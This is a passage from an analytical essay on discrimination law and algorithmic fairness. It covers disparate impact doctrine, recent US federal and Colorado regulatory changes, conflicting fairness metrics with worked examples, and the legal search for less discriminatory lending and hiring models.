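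The third premise is about evidence. Judges have often relied on common sense, for example to infer that a rule against headscarves mostly affects Muslim women. Nobody has such intuitions about a model that combines 300 inputs, and a rejected applicant can't see whom the model accepted. Courts will therefore need statistics much more often, but they have no settled way of choosing them. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a company building one fairness measure into its software is making a choice the law leaves to judges.

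Numbers are still useful. A lender that makes 50,000 decisions a month can't ask a judge about each one, and without some measurement it won't notice a problem until somebody sues. Wachter and colleagues accept this and recommend their own statistic, which compares groups after accounting for a legitimate factor such as qualifications. They want companies and courts to use it as a common starting point for arguments about fairness.

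A ratio can therefore serve as a warning. When it signals a gap, someone should find out which practice caused the gap and whether the company can justify it. The company misuses the ratio if it treats the absence of a warning as proof that it hasn't discriminated, or adjusts the model until the warning disappears. The vendor in the hiring example did this by testing at a cut-off of 55, which the employer didn't use. The argument against automation is strong against using the ratio to certify a model, but rather weak against using it for monitoring.

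### How past discrimination gets into a model

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explain in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) how a model can discriminate even when nobody intends it to. Their first point is that someone has to define what the model predicts. "Good employee" might mean high sales, good reviews or staying for five years, and each definition favours different people.

A model learns from examples, which may record earlier prejudice. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that imitated the staff's past choices. The program agreed with the staff at least 90% of the time. It also marked down women and people with non-European names, as the staff had done. An official inquiry estimated that this might have denied interviews to as many as 60 people a year.

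Even accurate training examples can be incomplete. If a bank has lent to few people from some group, it has little data on which of them repay, and its model will make more mistakes about that group. Inputs can also be too crude. An employer that relies on the reputation of an applicant's university will overlook able people who went to a cheaper one.

The last mechanism works even with perfect data. Inputs that predict the outcome may also correlate with a protected characteristic, because society distributes education, income and neighbourhoods unequally. Such an input is a proxy, which gives the model information about the characteristic even though the model never receives the characteristic itself.

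Barocas and Selbst are therefore pessimistic about Title VII. Disparate treatment rarely applies, since nobody intended the result. Disparate impact looks more promising, but the second step of the test favours the employer, because an accurate model is designed to predict something the employer cares about. At the third step, the claimant has to find a better model without access to the data. An employer could therefore win with a model that faithfully reproduces old inequalities.

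How far this is right depends on what judges accept as business necessity. A judge who demands evidence about actual job performance would reject the St George's program, because it was accurate only in the sense that it agreed with biased people. The same judge would have more difficulty with a model that correctly predicts weaker performance by people who went to worse schools. Barocas and Selbst think this difficulty is political, because people disagree about whether discrimination law should only stop unfair decisions or also reduce disadvantages that the employer did not create.

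### A model that never sees race

Suppose a lender's model doesn't use race as an input but deducts points for certain postcodes. Of 1,000 Black applicants, 600 live in those postcodes, as do 100 of 1,000 white applicants. The lender approves 40% of applicants in those postcodes and 70% elsewhere, whatever their race.

| | In the marked postcodes | Elsewhere | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 240 of 600 | 280 of 400 | 520 of 1,000 |
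| White applicants | 40 of 100 | 630 of 900 | 670 of 1,000 |

Within each area the lender approves both groups at the same rate, but the overall impact ratio is 52 ÷ 67 = 0.78.

A claim of disparate treatment succeeds if the lender picked the postcodes in order to avoid Black borrowers. If the training process gave postcodes their weight because they helped predict default, the claim probably fails. It probably fails even if the lender later learns about the gap and keeps the model, since the Supreme Court distinguished in a 1979 constitutional case between acting because of a harm to a group and acting in spite of it. A lender worried about such claims may prefer not to run the test.

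Disparate impact fits the case better. The lender would have to show that postcodes improve its predictions once it knows applicants' incomes and payment histories. Even then, a claimant could propose a model that uses, say, records of rent payments and predicts defaults equally well.

The Court of Justice has decided a similar case that did not involve a computer. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa put its meters about six metres up, out of reach, in a mostly Roma district, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said that people in the district tampered with the meters. A shopkeeper there complained that she could not read hers. In 2015 the Court held that she could sue even though she was not Roma, and that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnicity. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination. Preventing fraud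 was a legitimate aim, but the Bulgarian court had to check whether other measures would work and whether the burden on residents was disproportionate. EU law could apply to the lender in the same way, and a white resident of a marked postcode might also be able to sue.

Deleting the postcode would leave other proxies in the data, such as the applicant's school. Less obviously, Ferrara points out, a model can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out and approval rates look equal. To detect this, Ferrara and colleagues compute Shapley values for each decision and train a second model to predict each person's group from those values. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if approval rates are equal. *Teal* suggests that American judges could take such a finding seriously, though Title VII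 lets an employer defend its process as a whole if nobody can separate the parts.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability from their rules, guidance and enforcement. Its rationale is that liability for unequal results pushes companies to balance their numbers by race, and that this balancing is itself discrimination. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so its effect depends on what each agency controls.

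The biggest change so far is in credit. For almost fifty years, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply to lending. The CFPB removed that statement in a final rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by a consumer law centre that opposes the change, reproduces the new commentary. Under that commentary, a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". On this reading, a lender whose model learned to use postcodes during training does not break the law.

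The CFPB bases its argument on the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which does favour its position. In 2015 the Supreme Court explained that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its wording refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's motives. The Act forbids discriminating "on the basis of" race and other grounds, and has no phrase about effects like the one in Title VII. Opponents have the law's history on their side. The committee reports behind the Act endorsed the effects test by name, eight federal bodies jointly accepted it in 1994, and Congress amended the Act repeatedly without objecting. Since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation, so they will decide the question themselves. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, and the conservative majority may well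 side with the CFPB.

Two lawsuits are under way. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. Two of the four plaintiffs are private companies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026): BLDS, which does statistical analysis for banks and others, and the software developer SolasAI. The companies may help establish standing, which requires that a plaintiff has been harmed by the rule. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies standing as a typical obstacle for advocacy groups. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Boston's federal district court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's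 *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

Other federal laws still cover disparate impact, at least on paper:

| Decision | Federal statute | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, promotion, dismissal | Title VII | In the statute since 1991, so only Congress can remove it |
| Mortgages and housing | Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2015; the housing department has proposed repealing its own regulation |
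| Credit cards, car loans, personal and business loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The CFPB's rule rejects it; judges have yet to rule on the challenges |

The statutes have less effect if nobody enforces them. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, which leaves workers to sue at their own expense. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. Seyfarth, an employers' law firm, notes that a commissioner defended these data as necessary for disparate impact cases. Employers must still file the reports until a rule is final. Without them, regulators would find it harder to identify which employers to investigate.

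State law fills part of the gap. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws on credit discrimination, and Maryland amended its housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that existing protections remain enforceable. Smith (2026) welcomed the guidance in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. A national lender therefore still has reason to test its models, but a borrower's rights now depend more on where she lives.

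### Colorado's duty of care, and its repeal

Colorado went furthest in applying discrimination law specifically to AI. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact on protected grounds. Deployers also had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact. Companies that met the listed duties were presumed to have taken reasonable care. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, and legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026.

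Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued on 9 April 2026 to halt Colorado's AI act. It argued that the act was unconstitutionally vague because it did not adequately define terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports that xAI also argued that vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement when only the attorney general can enforce a law. A developer can't tell in advance what gap a prosecutor will find too large, or what care will seem reasonable. The company also claimed that the act regulated business outside Colorado, denied equal protection and violated free speech by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026).

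The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, divide the department's equal protection argument in two. First, a developer that faces liability for unintended gaps will alter its outputs by race or sex to close them, so the state in effect compels discrimination. This worry has some basis in a 2009 Supreme Court ruling against New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates did well. Second, the act exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The department reads this exemption as permission to discriminate in one direction.

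Most of these objections have good answers. Negligence law has always required reasonable care without setting a number, and the act covered only *unlawful* treatment or impact, which judges have been defining since *Griggs*. The act applied to systems that make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, loans and the like, and refusing someone a loan is conduct, even if software puts the refusal into words. On equal protection, disparate impact law doesn't require equal numbers, since a company can keep any practice that it can justify and that nobody can improve on. Dropping a useless penalty for career gaps also helps men with gaps. Title VII already forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex, so a developer could not lawfully sell them that solution. The diversity exemption is harder to defend, although it only exempted such systems from the Colorado act and did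 not legalise anything that other laws forbid.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) counts the duty of care and the impact assessments among the act's important safety and testing requirements. Defenders also made the practical argument that these provisions required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained, which matters because a rejected applicant can rarely detect it.

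The two main objections were vagueness and equal protection, and fixing the first would have worsened the second. Colorado could have cured the vagueness by writing in a threshold such as 0.8, but a fixed number would have given developers a stronger motive to adjust results by race, which is what the Justice Department feared. A state that wants to avoid quotas has to leave some room for judgement. In my view the equal protection claim was more serious than the vagueness claim, but accepting it in full would also threaten the disparate impact provisions of Title VII and the Fair Housing Act.

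No judge has ruled on any of it. On 27 April, the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) granted both sides' request to bar the attorney general from enforcing the Colorado AI Act, or any replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the duty of care with disclosure duties. General discrimination law still applies to decisions that use these tools. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the new act divides liability in discrimination cases between developer and deployer by relative fault, and voids contract terms that shift one party's liability for discrimination to the other.

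EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, since most of the provisions xAI challenged are gone. But Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the suspension was still in force. The order gave xAI 28 days to file its request after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. Davis Wright Tremaine counts from the new statute, which gives a deadline of 11 June. The wording can also mean 28 days after Colorado adopts rules under the new statute, which it had done by 2 December. On that reading, xAI may still have time to file, and the new act could take effect on 1 January 2027 with the attorney general, its only enforcer, unable to act on violations.

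## What fairness metrics measure, and why they conflict

xAI complained that a developer could not tell how large a gap between groups would break Colorado's 2024 act. It could also have asked which gap counts. A fairness metric is a number computed from a model's outputs that compares how groups fare, and researchers have proposed dozens of them. Usually no tool can satisfy all of the common ones at once, so a company that passes one test may have to fail another.

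### One tool, two groups

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs, and 500 of the applicants from A and 200 of those from B are qualified. A screening tool selects 500 people from A, 400 of them qualified, and 200 from B, 160 of them qualified.

| Metric | Formula for each group | A | B | Idea behind requiring equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | selected ÷ all applicants | 50% | 20% | Groups should share opportunities in proportion to their numbers |
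| Equal true positive rates (TPR) | qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people | 80% | 80% | Qualified people should have the same chance whatever their group |
| Equal false positive rates (FPR) | unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people | 20% | 5% | Mistakes about unqualified people should be equally common in each group |
| Equal precision (PPV, for positive predictive value) | qualified people selected ÷ everyone selected | 80% | 80% | Being selected should mean the same thing in each group |

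The employer can correctly say that qualified people in both groups have an 80% chance of an interview, while a critic can correctly say that an unqualified person from A is four times as likely to get one as an unqualified person from B. The impact ratio, which compares the groups' selection rates, is 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Calibration applies to the score, before anyone sets a cut-off. Of the people a model gives a 70% chance of being qualified, 70% should turn out to be qualified, in each group separately. As a formula, P(qualified | score = s, group) = s. A score then means the same thing in every group, so a recruiter has no reason to trust a 70 from group A more than a 70 from group B.

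### Comparing one person with another

Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalised in 2012, applies the old principle of treating like cases alike. For any two applicants x and y, it demands |P(x) − P(y)| ≤ d(x, y), where P is the chance of selection and d is how much the two differ in ways that matter for the job. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, note that it requires nothing specific until somebody chooses d, and people rarely agree on which differences matter. A hard cut-off at 60 points can also conflict with individual fairness, because applicants with 59 and 60 points get opposite results.

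Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that belonging to a group not cause the result, so a person would have had the same chance of selection in another group: P(selected if in A | her record) = P(selected if in B | her record). Swapping the name on a CV tests only part of this. If the applicant with 58 points had been a man, he might never have had the ten-month career gap, and he would then have scored 68 and got the interview. In that case the hiring model would violate counterfactual fairness even though it never sees anyone's sex. Nobody can observe the career she would have had as a man, so the answer depends on a causal model of how sex affects careers, and two competent experts could build different ones.

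### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between metrics became famous through COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of high-rated people in each group went on to reoffend.

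Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to show that ProPublica and Northpointe had both reported correct figures. ProPublica compared false positive rates, while Northpointe compared precision. Simple arithmetic links the two measures.

Take a group of N people, of whom a share p is qualified (or, for COMPAS, reoffends). This share is the group's base rate. The tool selects N × p × TPR qualified people. If these make up a share PPV of everyone selected, then the tool must also have selected N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV unqualified people. Dividing by the number of unqualified people in the group, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

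FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

In the hiring example, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for B. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rate, p. Whenever base rates differ, a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates must have unequal false positive rates, unless everyone it selects is qualified.

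In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, the formula would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants, which widened the gap further. Chouldechova found that moving the cut-off did not remove the gap.

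A tool can have different false positive rates for two groups even if it treats similar people alike. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives an example in which 90% of professional thieves and 10% of amateur thieves reoffend. Suppose a tool predicts that every professional will reoffend and no amateur will. Its false positive rate is 53% in a group of 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, but 1% in a group of 10 professionals and 100 amateurs, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. Nobody can tell from the error rates alone whether a gap comes from biased records or from a real difference in base rates.

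### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required scores to be calibrated in each group and the average score to be the same in both groups, separately for qualified and unqualified people.

In a calibrated group, the average score equals p, the share of people who are qualified. If qualified people average x and unqualified people average y, then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, so y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p). If half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, and qualified people average 0.8 in both groups, then unqualified people must average 0.2 in A and 0.05 in B. Both groups can be calibrated and have the same averages for qualified and unqualified people only if their base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly (x = 1 and y = 0).

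The result holds for any method of producing scores. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human judges, so an employer can't avoid the conflict by going back to recruiters. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers studying educational and employment tests had already found incompatible definitions of fairness by the 1970s.

### The price of a better ratio

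Suppose the employer leaves its 500 selections from A unchanged and selects more people from B.

| Selected from B | Qualified among them | Impact ratio | Precision in B | FPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 0.4 | 80% | 5% |
| 320 | 160 | 0.64 | 50% | 20% |
| 400 | at most 200 | 0.8 | at most 50% | at least 25% |
| 500 | at most 200 | 1.0 | at most 40% | at least 37.5% |

In the second row, both of B's error rates equal A's. To match them, the employer interviews 120 more people from B, all of them unqualified, and it is hard to argue that this benefits anyone. Equal false positive rates make more sense for COMPAS, where a false positive may keep someone in jail.

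The employer could reach a ratio of 0.8 by selecting 400 people from B, but only 200 people in B are qualified, and the tool already found all but 40 of them. The employer could instead select only 250 people from A, but then at least 150 qualified people would lose their interviews and nobody in B would gain one.

A yes-or-no decision can have both equal selection rates and equal precision across groups, but *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that the true positive rates must then be inversely proportional to the base rates. For example, if the employer selected 200 people from each group, and 160 of each 200 were qualified, it would select 80% of the qualified people in B and 32% of those in A.

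A court would ask whether the employer can justify its definition of "qualified". These calculations take that definition as given, so they do not settle what the employer legally owes anyone.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people insist on. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed differences between groups of up to 5 percentage points in precision and both error rates. If the base rates were less than 20 points apart, many combinations of rates met all three conditions. They then searched five real datasets for selections of people that met the conditions, and often found them. But for one Ukrainian school exam they found none at any selection size they tried, although the base rates for girls and boys were only 6 points apart. The search also used known outcomes to pick people, so it shows that such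 selections existed, but building a model that finds them in advance is much harder.

A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a gap. The base rates in the hiring example are 30 points apart, but the employer could pass a 5-point test by selecting fewer people. If it selected 125 people from A, 100 of them qualified, and 50 from B, 40 of them qualified, precision would be 80% and the true positive rate 20% in both groups. The false positive rates would be 5% for A and 1.25% for B, less than 4 points apart. Unqualified people from A would still be four times as likely to get an interview as unqualified people from B, and the impact ratio would remain 0.4.

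The base rates may be wrong. Employers usually use managers' ratings to decide who counts as qualified, and Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as future arrest, which also depends on whom the police choose to arrest. Suppose managers underrated 100 qualified people in B, so that 300 were qualified instead of the recorded 200, and the tool selected 5 of those 100. It would have found 165 of the 300, a true positive rate of 55%, but the employer's report would still show 80%.

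Adjusting the data can make this worse by hiding it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues that resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual metrics then showed parity, but the researchers still found a gap of about 10% when they used data from an audit study, in which matched applications differ only in the characteristic being tested.

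Even an accurate base rate may reflect injustice, for instance if fewer people in B are qualified because their schools were worse. The best argument for demographic parity is that it requires equal selection rates despite this difference, while equal true positive rates allow the difference to carry over into selection. Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal precision can hold together when people adjust their behaviour to the decision rule.

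### Finding out who was qualified, and who belongs to which group

An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. It can compute selection rates from its own files, but true and false positive rates require knowing which rejected people would have done well. This is a practical reason rules so often rely on selection rates. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026), a study with a large European job platform, found that staff could not feasibly judge every candidate by hand. The alternative was to let a matching algorithm estimate who was qualified, which risks testing one model against the biases of another.

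Every group metric also requires knowing who belongs to which group. In Europe, the GDPR treats sex and age as ordinary personal data, but it generally bars companies from processing special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Companies can ask for explicit consent, but a job applicant who fears rejection is hardly free to refuse.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Union extended this permission to other companies and moved it to Article 4a. A company that relies on it must pseudonymise the data, limit their re-use, control who has access, avoid sharing them with other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection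 authorities had asked in January for the permission to stay narrow.

Two of these conditions make outside checks harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop an employer from giving individual records to an independent auditor, although the employer could still share totals. Once the employer has deleted the data, nobody can repeat the test for a rejected applicant's lawyer.

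It is also unclear how far the permission covers decisions made once the tool is in use. For vendors of high-risk systems, Article 4a refers to the duty to check training and test data. He et al., writing before the law was final, thought deployers would face the same limit. The adopted wording for deployers doesn't mention those datasets, so an employer has a reasonable argument that it may test its live decisions.

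### Guessing people's groups

A company that cannot ask people about their ethnicity can estimate it. American regulators and lenders have commonly done this by combining surnames and addresses with census figures. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are white, and Black people are four times as likely as white people to live in her area. The odds that she is Black are 0.3 × 4 to 0.7 × 1, or 1.2 to 0.7, so the method estimates a 63% chance that she is Black.

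Random errors in guessing people's groups make gaps between the groups look smaller. Suppose an employer selects 50% of 1,000 people from group A and 36% of 1,000 from group B, a ratio of 0.72, but the guesses misclassify 200 people from each group. The guessed group A then contains 800 people from A and 200 from B, and its selection rate is 47.2%. The rate for the guessed group B is 38.8%. The measured ratio is therefore 0.82, so the employer appears to comply with the four-fifths rule when it actually breaches it.

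Non-random errors can have the opposite effect. The Black applicants the method identifies mostly live in largely Black areas. If those areas are poorer and a lender approves fewer people there, the estimated gap will be larger than the real one. A lender can therefore dispute an unfavourable estimate in good faith, and can also use a favourable one to deflect criticism.

In Europe, estimating someone's ethnicity may not avoid the legal limits on using sensitive data. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the special protection for such data extends to data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly, which probably includes an estimate of ethnicity.

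### Computing a gap without seeing the data

He and colleagues propose a way to compute fairness metrics without letting the employer see anyone's answers. After applicants hear the result of their application, an independent third party invites them to state a characteristic such as their ethnicity. It turns each answer into a number, for example 2, and adds a random number, for example 731. The employer receives the sum, 733, while the third party keeps −731 and deletes the original answer. Neither number alone reveals the answer. The two organisations then run an encrypted calculation that adds the two sets of numbers and releases only group totals. People who decline get dummy values, so the employer can't tell who answered.

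The platform tested the calculation on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates, and it took about 46 minutes. This is good evidence that the computation is practical at scale, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the scheme, because the platform used only age and gender, which candidates had already volunteered, and acted as the third party itself. A real deployment would require trusting the two organisations not to pool their numbers.

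Nobody knows yet how many rejected applicants would answer. If the people who decline differ from those who reply, the metrics will be inaccurate. Small numbers also make the metrics imprecise. If 25 people from a group reply and the employer selected 5 of them, the selection rate is 20%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 36%.

The platform had hoped to use the system for automatic warnings, but struggled to do so because the team could not settle on legally appropriate thresholds for the metrics.

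### When the company chooses the metric

Grazioso and colleagues observe that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies how to measure bias. That leaves the choice to vendors and standards bodies, and eventually to the courts. New York City, however, prescribes the impact ratio for hiring tools. Some flexibility is sensible. For example, a doctor would not want a test to diagnose a disease equally often in men and women if the disease is more common in one sex.

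A company that may choose its fairness metric can compute all of them and publish the one that makes it look best. The employer in the example would report equal precision. It would want high precision anyway, because unqualified candidates waste its interviewers' time, so meeting this metric takes almost no extra effort. The qualified people it rejects care about the true positive rate, and a group with few jobs may care most about selection rates. A law that requires only "fair" treatment, without specifying a metric, lets the employer choose which of these concerns to address.

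Requiring more metrics helps, but it cannot certify a tool. Smola and Smola prove that if the data for two groups differ at all, a tool can pass every test on any finite list and still fail some other test. That other test may concern a difference nobody cares about, so a lawmaker can reasonably pick the few tests that matter.

A simpler rule would make the employer publish the counts behind the metrics. For A, these are 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people selected, and 100 qualified and 400 unqualified people rejected. For B, in the same order, they are 160, 40, 40 and 760. Anyone could compute the selection rates, error rates and precision from these eight numbers, regardless of which metric the employer chose to advertise. The employer would also have to disclose how it decided who was qualified, because mistakes in that decision distort all of these metrics except the selection rate.

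## The search for a less discriminatory model

A lender that measures the gap between groups learns only how its own model behaves. A disparate impact case can also depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative would have met the lender's needs equally well. Claimants rarely found one for older practices such as diploma requirements. They have a better chance with software, because the model a company picked is seldom the only one that meets its needs.

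Equally accurate models can make different predictions, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Two models that are each right about 80% of applicants can be wrong about different people. If one wrongly refuses mostly women and the other spreads its mistakes evenly, they will approve women at different rates. Minor choices can produce such differences, including which inputs the developers use, how they fill in missing data, and which random numbers they start training from. Developers already compare many versions of a model, but usually only on accuracy.

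### Three candidates for one lender

Suppose a lender tests three models on the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. In each group, 800 people repaid and 200 defaulted. Model A, which the lender uses now, counts years in the current job. Model B counts total years in work instead, and Model C ignores employment.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Defaulters approved | Correct decisions |
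|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 560 | 14 points | 70 | 76.0% |
| Model B | 680 | 600 | 8 points | 85 | 75.5% |
| Model C | 640 | 620 | 2 points | 120 | 71.0% |

Before comparing the models, the lender has to decide how much accuracy it is willing to lose. If it accepts a loss of up to 1 point, B qualifies, C does not, and the lender should switch to B. In a real search, it would train hundreds of candidates and plot each one's accuracy against its gap. It would then choose the model with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough, test that model on data not used in the search, and record what it tried and why it stopped searching.

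The choice of performance measure can determine which model a lender adopts. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) cites a rule of thumb that a lender needs three good loans to break even on one default. If each repaid loan earns 1 unit and each default costs 3, A earns 1,190 − 210 = 980 units and B earns 1,195 − 255 = 940. A lender would therefore adopt B if it tolerated a 1-point loss of accuracy, but keep A if it tolerated a 1% loss of profit.

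### Who should have to look

On the usual reading of the law, the claimant has to find a less discriminatory alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that this makes little sense for software, because the developer can look for alternatives far more easily than the claimant can. They want the law to require lenders, employers and landlords to make a reasonable search before deploying a model.

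The legal argument for a duty to search rests on the word "necessary". A model is hardly necessary if its developer could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap. In the early 1970s several appeal courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described the alternative as something the claimant could show, but did not expressly reject the earlier approach. In 1991 Congress adopted the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before a ruling it wanted to undo, but the law was already unclear on that date. Judges could therefore recognise a duty to search, but they are not required to.

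Black and colleagues would require companies to obtain or estimate demographic data, measure gaps before and after launch, search for alternatives, and have a process for adopting them. How much a company should spend would depend partly on the size of the gap and on what its competitors do. Some changes require few resources. In models that select tax returns for audit, researchers reduced disparities without new data by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud.

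The best evidence from practice comes from Upstart, an American company whose models assess borrowers. It voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried different subsets of the inputs and different training settings, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around Upstart's own measure. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, arguing that the alternative would reduce accuracy too much. The two sides never agreed on how to tell whether two models perform equally well. The work took most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

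### Finding the best alternative by calculation

Trying variants can reveal a better model, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Gillis and colleagues devised a search that can also show that no better model exists within a certain class. It covers only linear models, such as points-based scorecards. A solver looks for the weights that minimise the gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused. To protect the lender, the alternative may not refuse a larger share of good borrowers overall, or approve a larger share of defaulters, than the current model does.

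The 18 audits covered three datasets, two types of current model and three sets of market conditions. For the more complex type of model, both constraints were relaxed by half a point. Every audit found an alternative with a smaller gap, and in 14 the solver proved that no linear model could do better. In credit data from FICO, the current model's refusal rate for good borrowers with little credit history was 13.9 percentage points higher than for other good borrowers. The alternative cut this gap to 3.3 points.

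The gap still shrank in 15 of the 18 audits when the models were tested on people whose data the search had not used. In the FICO example it fell from 10.2 points to 2.3. The constraints that protect the lender were met much less reliably. In all 12 audits on the FICO data and a small German dataset, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters than the current model did. In one German audit, the alternative approved 62% of defaulters and the current model 34%, so a lender could fairly deny that the two were equally effective.

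### What counts as "less discriminatory"

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain why measured results alone cannot settle whether a less discriminatory model exists. Consider a rule that approves everyone in the old records who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. It makes no mistakes on the old records and produces no gap in approval rates between groups of new applicants. By these measures it beats any real model, but approving every new applicant would ruin the lender. More realistic models can also fit past data too closely. Developers guard against this by testing on held-back data, but by the time a case reaches court, the claimant may have seen all the data.

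Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap. A judge might be suspicious, for example, if the claimant's model is far more complicated than the company's. This numerical part of discrimination law therefore still depends on a standard of reasonableness. Two models can also look identical before launch but differ once real applicants arrive, and a claimant who sees the later data can choose the one that did better. They prefer to judge whether the company did wrong by the data it had before launch, but would use all the data to improve future decisions.

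A company may also object that a smaller gap must cost accuracy. This is true of a perfect model, which selects exactly the qualified people and so reproduces any difference in base rates. Laufer and colleagues calculate how good a model has to be before this limit matters. They define its usefulness as U = TPR − λ × FPR, where λ is the weight the company gives to false positives. If randomised decisions are allowed, an alternative with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists whenever U is no higher than

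U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂)

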